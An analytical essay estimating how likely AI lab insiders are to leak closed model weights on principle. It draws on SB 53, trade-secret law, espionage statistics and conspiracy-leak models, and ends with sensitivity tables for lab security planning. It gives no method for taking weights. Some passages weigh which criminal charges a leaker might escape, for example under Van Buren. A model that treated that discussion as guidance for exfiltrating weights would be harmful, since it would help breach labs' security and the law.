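California's SB 53 is the most relevant whistleblower law, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a danger, or from making rules that prevent them from reporting it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

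The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and probably many engineers. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees may report only to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, which excludes an outside safety organisation like the one in the OpenAI case.

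Whistleblower protections don't cover releasing weights. Keeping a model closed isn't an offence or a catastrophic risk, so there is nothing to report, and the general public is not a permitted recipient. Weights also reveal very little about what a company has done wrong.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". If someone takes a frontier model's weights and a death or injury results, the developer must report it to the state as a critical safety incident.

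Some insiders who favour openness have a complaint that the law recognises. SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A researcher who believes the lab has exaggerated its model's safety could report that, and an official could investigate without anyone publishing the model. Another California law protects employees in any job who report a suspected breach of any law to the authorities. It would probably cover someone who reported a plan to misuse a model for political power.

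Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can't be held liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The European Union's whistleblower rules, which now cover breaches of its AI Act, can also protect someone who goes public when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Both laws protect people who report breaches of law, so neither would cover someone who simply disagreed with a lab's release policy.

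The law gives openness advocates no formal way to challenge a lab's decision to keep a model closed. Their lawful options are to persuade the company, persuade politicians or leave.

### The penalties for taking weights

The weights of a closed model almost certainly count as a trade secret, which American law defines as information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison. If the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, the crime becomes economic espionage, and the maximum penalty rises to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of both trade secret theft and economic espionage.

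Ordinary trade secret theft requires an intention to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. A person who published a model for the good of science could argue, as Ding could not, that they had no such intention. Prosecutors would answer that anyone who gives a lab's main product to its competitors knows who will profit. No court appears to have decided the question for model weights. Economic espionage does not require an economic benefit, so someone who handed weights to a ministry in their home country would have a weaker defence than someone who posted them online, even if they cared just as much about fairness between countries.

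Other charges might also be harder to prove than they seem. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not break the main federal hacking law by misusing information they were allowed to access. An engineer who was allowed to read the weights might therefore escape that charge, but one who bypassed a restriction to reach them would not. Export controls are a more serious danger to a leaker. If the government had placed a model under them, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, wilfully sending the weights abroad could bring up to 20 years in prison.

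The lab could also sue. A court can order a person who took a trade secret to pay for the owner's losses, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. Few employees could pay even a small part of what a frontier model costs to train. A leaker would probably also lose any unvested shares.

Heavy penalties deter people only if they expect to be caught. The person who leaked LLaMA could hide among everyone Meta had sent copies to. At a lab that followed RAND's advice on copying, investigators would start with a list of at most 20 names.

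## Estimating how likely a principled leak is

Four numbers determine how many principled leaks to expect from a lab in a year:

expected leaks a year = N × b × w × s

N is the number of people able to copy a model's weights, and b is the share of them who think it seriously wrong to withhold the model. w is the yearly chance that one of these believers tries to leak it instead of pursuing lawful alternatives. s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, which reflects how difficult the weights are to copy.

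Outsiders don't know any of these numbers, and even the labs can only guess at b and w, so the values below are illustrative. They show what a belief about insiders implies and which guesses make the most difference.

### A worked example

Suppose 500 people at a lab can copy its best model, and 10 per cent of them think withholding it from the public is seriously wrong. Suppose also that each of those 50 has a 0.2 per cent chance of trying to leak it in a given year, and that 30 per cent of attempts succeed. The expected number of leaks is then 500 × 0.10 × 0.002 × 0.30 = 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years.

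Each of the 500 people has, on average, a 0.006 per cent chance of leaking the model in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.99994^500, or about 97 per cent, which leaves a 3 per cent chance of at least one leak at the lab each year. Five labs like this would have 0.15 expected leaks a year between them and a 14 per cent chance of at least one. If nothing changed for five years, that chance would grow to 53 per cent.

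The figure of 500 people is a compromise between the 20 whom RAND would allow to copy the weights and the 2,000 to 3,000 whom a critic guessed might count as sophisticated insiders at Anthropic. The 10 per cent is lower than the 22 per cent of researchers who told Zhang's team that authors must always share a trained model, because people committed to openness tend to avoid closed labs. The success rate assumes a lab with some but not all of the protections RAND recommends against insiders. The 0.2 per cent is the least supported figure, because no one has surveyed people on the question and few would answer it honestly.

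If each lab cut the number of people able to copy its model from 500 to 50, the chance of a principled leak across five labs would fall to about 1.5 per cent a year. A lab can do this without knowing its employees' beliefs. The actual reduction in risk would be smaller if most of the people who lost access were never likely to leak, and larger if the remaining 50 became more afraid of getting caught because there were fewer suspects.

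### How little a clean record proves

No lab employee is publicly known to have leaked a frontier model on principle. How strongly this suggests that the risk is tiny depends on how many people have had the chance to leak one, and for how long.

The "rule of three", which gives an upper limit when nobody in a survey admits to planning a leak, also works for years without a leak. If leaks happen at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none falls to 5 per cent over a period in which about three would be expected. The highest rate that fits a clean record is therefore about three divided by the number of years observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that drug researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect.

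Suppose 1,000 people across all the labs have each been able to copy a leading model for five years. That makes 5,000 person-years of access, so the upper limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent per person a year. At that rate, 1,000 people would produce 0.6 leaks a year on average, so a record this short can't rule out a 45 per cent chance of at least one leak in the coming year.

The limit is the highest rate that the record comfortably allows, not a best guess. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make side effects that nobody has observed look more common than they are. In the worked example, the rate per person is a tenth of the limit, which gives a 74 per cent chance of no leak in 5,000 person-years. At a tenth of that rate, the chance would be 97 per cent. A clean record is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower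 rate, so it does little to show which rate is right.

More years without a leak would lower the upper limit, but slowly. To bring it down to a 1 per cent chance a year that any of 1,000 people leaks weights, the labs would need about 300,000 person-years without a leak, which would take those people 300 years.

The leak count is also zero only because it excludes LLaMA and Miqu, which probably leaked through outsiders with lawful copies. If N includes partners and customers, the count should include both leaks.

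A count of zero also means little unless somebody would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells researchers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before they treat finding none as reassuring. The public would notice a leaked frontier model online but might never hear of a handover to a state. If the public would learn of only one handover in five, the 5,000 person-years would count as only 1,000. The upper limit would then be three handovers a year among 1,000 people, which rules out almost nothing.

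*Missing data as data* notes that if 99 per cent of a city's people say they have not been burgled, burglary there is probably rare, provided they are telling the truth. But a lab that had lost a model might not admit it.

### How quickly shared secrets come out

Because the labs' own record provides so little evidence, it is worth trying rates from elsewhere. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long a large group can keep a secret, in order to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. His model has nearly the same form as the one above. If each person has a chance p of exposing the secret in a year, the chance that all N people keep quiet is (1 − p)^N. He used one minus that as the yearly rate of leaks, which for a group of a few hundred is almost exactly N × p. In the worked example, p is b × w × s.

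Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each one came out, and calculated p from that chance and the number of people and years involved.

- Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years. With 30,000 staff, this gives about 4 leaks per million people a year.
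- Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, 25 years after the study had become clearly unethical. With 6,700 staff, the rate is again about 4 per million.
- Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI six years after the bureau learned of the problem. With 500 staff, the rate is 245 per million.

For a lab where 500 people can copy the weights, these rates give a yearly chance of between 0.2 and 12 per cent. The worked example's estimate of 3 per cent falls within that range, but the range is so wide that it only weakly supports the estimate.

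Grimes's mathematics also needed a correction. In his original graphs, the chance that a secret had come out could fall as the people who knew it died, even though an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the expected leaks over each period. His main results assumed a group of constant size, so they did not change. One commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) was surprised that the error seemed to trouble Grimes and the journal's editor so little.

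The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. This makes the rates too high. But to be generous to believers in conspiracies, Grimes also counted whole agencies, although most of their staff knew nothing of the secret. This makes the rates too low. If only 1,000 people had known enough to expose PRISM, its rate would have been 30 times higher. No one knows which error is larger.

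Hagen adds that the three scandals have little in common. Doctors had published the Tuskegee results in medical journals, so the study was hardly a secret. He also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the scandals were not conspirators. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly answer that they worked for the institutions involved. That is enough for a comparison with AI labs, because an insider can have access without approving of a policy.

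Even exact leak rates for these scandals would be a poor guide to how often model weights will leak. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst exposed what they saw as wrongdoing, and the public needed only documents or testimony to understand it. A lab's decision to keep a model closed is already public, so there is nothing to expose. Whitehurst also wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before he went public, which suggests that some leaks happen only after lawful protest has failed. Grimes's p includes accidental disclosures, but a principled leak is deliberate, and nobody is likely to publish a terabyte of weights by mistake.

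Grimes's most useful conclusion for labs may be that secrets survive mainly because few people know them, and much less because those people are unusually discreet. At his lowest leak rate, a group that wants to keep its chance of exposure below 5 per cent over ten years can have no more than 1,257 members. The philosopher Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, accepts that arguments of this kind can't rule out a conspiracy by a small group. This is encouraging for a lab that has cut its access list to 50 people, because it suggests that a group that small could keep a secret.

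### Spies and leakers with security clearances

Americans with security clearances are a much larger group than the staff in Grimes's cases, and researchers have spent decades studying those who betrayed secrets. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) examined 209 people who committed espionage or related offences, using a database that personnel security researchers at the US Defense Department built from public sources.

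Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 37 per cent acted only or mainly for money. Another 35 per cent acted mainly out of "divided loyalties", meaning they put another country or a cause before the United States. Before 1980 the figures were 44 and 22 per cent, and during the 1980s they were 63 and 18 per cent. So conviction has become almost as common a motive as money.

However, "divided loyalties" is much broader than a belief in openness, since it also covers communists, supporters of terrorist groups and people who wanted to help a country where they had family. An engineer who gave weights to their home country might count, but one who posted them for everyone probably would not. Motives are also hard to judge, because Herbig's coders had to work from press reports and court records, and she notes that spies often describe their motives more generously after they are caught.

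Lack of payment is not a reliable sign that a spy acted on principle either. Sixty-eight per cent of the recent group were paid nothing. But across all periods, about half of the unpaid spies were caught before they could deliver anything, and only about a quarter acted from ideology or loyalty to another country.

These figures can also give a rough rate. FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* reported that 4.9 million people held clearances that year, and ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4.2 million in 2019. The government had published only three such counts by 2012, so an average of four million since 1990 is a guess. Herbig's figures imply that about 24 people began spying out of divided loyalties in those 26 years, or 0.23 per million clearance holders a year. At that rate, a lab where 500 people could copy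 the weights would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of a principled leak each year.

This rate is almost certainly too low for a lab. Herbig expects that some spies have not been caught. Most people with clearances also see nothing that a foreign government would pay much for, and in 2019 about 1.3 million of them were eligible for access but did not have it. But everyone counted in N can copy something extremely valuable. Some of Herbig's offenders had no clearance, though, so dividing by the number of cleared people slightly overstates the rate.

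People who leak secrets to the press are a closer match for someone who would publish weights, because they want the public to have the information. Only seven of the 209 people in Herbig's data are leakers of this kind, largely because leakers are rarely prosecuted. Between 2005 and 2009, the Justice Department received 153 reports of leaks, opened 26 investigations, identified 14 suspects and indicted nobody. If each report involved a different person, there were about 8 leakers per million people a year, more than 30 times the rate for spies with divided loyalties.

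Many of those leakers were not acting on principle. Officials also leak to test a policy, to look important or through carelessness. But Shamai Leibowitz, a contract translator for the FBI, comes close to a principled leaker. In April 2009, about three months after he started, he gave a blogger some 200 pages of secret transcripts from the Israeli embassy because he feared that Israel would attack Iran. He later told the judge that he had let his "idealism and misguided patriotism" get ahead of him. His case suggests that a newcomer can quickly become a leaker after seeing something that alarms them.

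Another case from 2009 shows how a short list helps investigators. The CIA released a secret analysis of North Korea to 95 people, and a Fox News reporter published its main points the same day. The FBI traced the leak to Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor, by comparing door records, phone calls and emails. If staff know that leaks can be traced this way, a lower N should also reduce w.

Leaking has become easier to do and harder to contain since the early years in Herbig's study. According to an essay published by the CIA, a 2003 article on the psychology of spies left out leaking because it was not then a leading threat. The essay attributes the change partly to the internet, mobile devices and social media. These tools help a leaker reach an audience but don't help much with copying a file of several terabytes from a guarded server.

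The table puts the rates side by side, with the Los Alamos rate that counts only Theodore Hall:

| Source of the rate | Leaks per million people a year | Yearly chance if 500 people have access |
|---|---|---|
| Spies with divided loyalties since 1990 (from Herbig) | 0.23 | 0.01% |
| PRISM (Grimes) | 4 | 0.2% |
| Reported leaks, 2005–2009 (from Herbig) | about 8 | 0.4% |
| Worked example | 60 | 3% |
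| Los Alamos, Hall only | about 170 | 8% |
| FBI forensics (Grimes) | 245 | 12% |
| Upper limit from the labs' clean record | 600 | 26% |

The highest outside rate is about a thousand times the lowest. The low rates come from huge groups in which most members had no secret worth leaking, and the high rates come from small groups famous for having leaked. The group of people who can copy an AI lab's weights is small, like Los Alamos, but nobody picked it for having leaked, so its true rate is probably somewhere in the middle of the table. That is still a wide range, and all the outside rates come from material that was far easier to remove than weights.

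### When many people change their minds at once

The calculations so far treat each insider's decision as independent. But people at the same lab read the same news and work under the same executives. A ban on open weights or a government takeover of a lab could give many of them the same reason to act in the same week.

This affects when leaks happen more than how many happen. Suppose the five labs together still average 0.15 leaks a year, but a crisis happens in one year out of ten. Normal years have 0.05 expected leaks, and crisis years have 1.05. The average chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 11 per cent, slightly lower than the 14 per cent under independence. In a crisis year, the chance is 65 per cent, with a 28 per cent chance of two or more leaks, so a lab that had prepared for an average year would be badly unprepared.

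A crisis could also add to the total. Grimes's corrected method can account for this because it adds up the expected leaks period by period. Suppose the government announces that it will take over a lab in two weeks, and 500 people there can copy the model. The share who think it seriously wrong to withhold the model rises from 10 to 30 per cent. They also become fifty times as willing to act, so that 10 per cent of them would try if the crisis lasted a year. With the same success rate, the expected number of leaks in those two weeks is 0.17. The chance of at least one is 16 per cent, more than five times the lab's normal risk for a whole year.

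An important assumption here is that staff get two weeks of warning. A government that took over a lab would probably restrict access at once, which would reduce both N and s. If it removed most people's access before it announced its plans, the danger might never arise. The risk is greatest after staff learn of a change and before the new controls take effect.

A crisis could also weaken rules that require two people to approve each copy. If the share of people willing to help with a leak rose from one in a thousand to one in ten, the chance that two people picked at random would both help would rise from one in a million to one in a hundred.

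Other effects would reduce the danger. Colleagues who share a worry can sign a letter or resign together, which is safer than leaking. Once one person has published a model, nobody else needs to. A ban on open weights could even lower b, if it followed a disaster that changed believers' minds. If a lab stopped selling its best model and used it only internally, more staff might object, but Delaney and colleagues think that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing one on public sale, and possibly harder.

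The closest thing to a test so far was the June 2026 ban on foreigners using two of Anthropic's models. Nobody is known to have leaked either model. But the ban lasted only 18 days, and anyone who gave a model to their own government would have kept quiet about it, so this is weak evidence of how staff would react to a permanent ban.

Historical clusters can mislead too, because a run of discoveries may only mean that investigators have improved. American authorities arrested 11 people for espionage in 1985, a record at the time, but one of them, the Navy radioman John Walker, had been spying for almost two decades.

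### A leading risk, or too rare to matter?

Security specialists often treat insiders as one of the main dangers to model weights, and Gekker and colleagues include them among the most significant theft risks. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper about people who secretly tamper with models, rates insider threats as "moderately likely" and lists ideology as a motive, alongside recruitment by foreign intelligence and personal grievances. It notes that junior engineers can have direct access to weights while attracting much less attention than executives.

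The opposite view is that principled leakers are too rare to deserve much attention. People who feel strongly about openness can work elsewhere, similar open models usually arrive within months, and a leaker would risk prison. No lab employee has yet leaked weights on principle, even when security was weaker than it is now.

Part of this disagreement is about which insiders people mean. The specialists count people who steal for money, under threat or for a foreign state, and only about a third of Herbig's recent group had divided loyalties. *AI Integrity* also covers tampering, which doesn't require getting a huge file out of the building, so s could be much higher for tampering than for a leak. Insiders could therefore be a leading risk even if those who act on a belief in openness are a small part of it.

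The remaining disagreement is about the four inputs. The next table changes one input in the worked example at a time and shows the resulting yearly chance of at least one leak across five labs. With no changes, that chance is 14 per cent.

| Input | Low guess | Chance | High guess | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, people able to copy | 50 | 1.5% | 2,000 | 45% |
| b, share who think it seriously wrong | 2% | 3% | 20% | 26% |
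| w, yearly chance that a believer tries | 0.01% | 0.7% | 1% | 53% |
| s, chance of success | 3% | 1.5% | 90% | 36% |

Opinion about openness makes the least difference of the four factors. Even if surveys could measure it exactly, someone could still believe the risk was very high or very low. The number of people able to copy the weights and their chance of success matter more, and a lab can measure the first and test the second. The factor w has the widest range, because outsiders cannot reliably tell a believer who would never leak from one who would leak if given a reason.

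The high guesses can't all be right. Together they would produce 18 leaks a year across the five labs, most of them presumably public, so even a short period without a known public leak is enough to rule out that combination. Anyone who thinks public leaks are a serious danger has to explain which of the inputs has kept them from happening so far.

No record rules out the low guesses, which together imply one leak in more than 60,000 years. But they require every lab to have excellent security, very few believers and almost no one willing to act, all at once and through every crisis. RAND's experts did not think labs were that secure, and Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its standard did not cover its best-placed insiders. A lab that counts on w being tiny also depends on the only input it can neither measure nor control.
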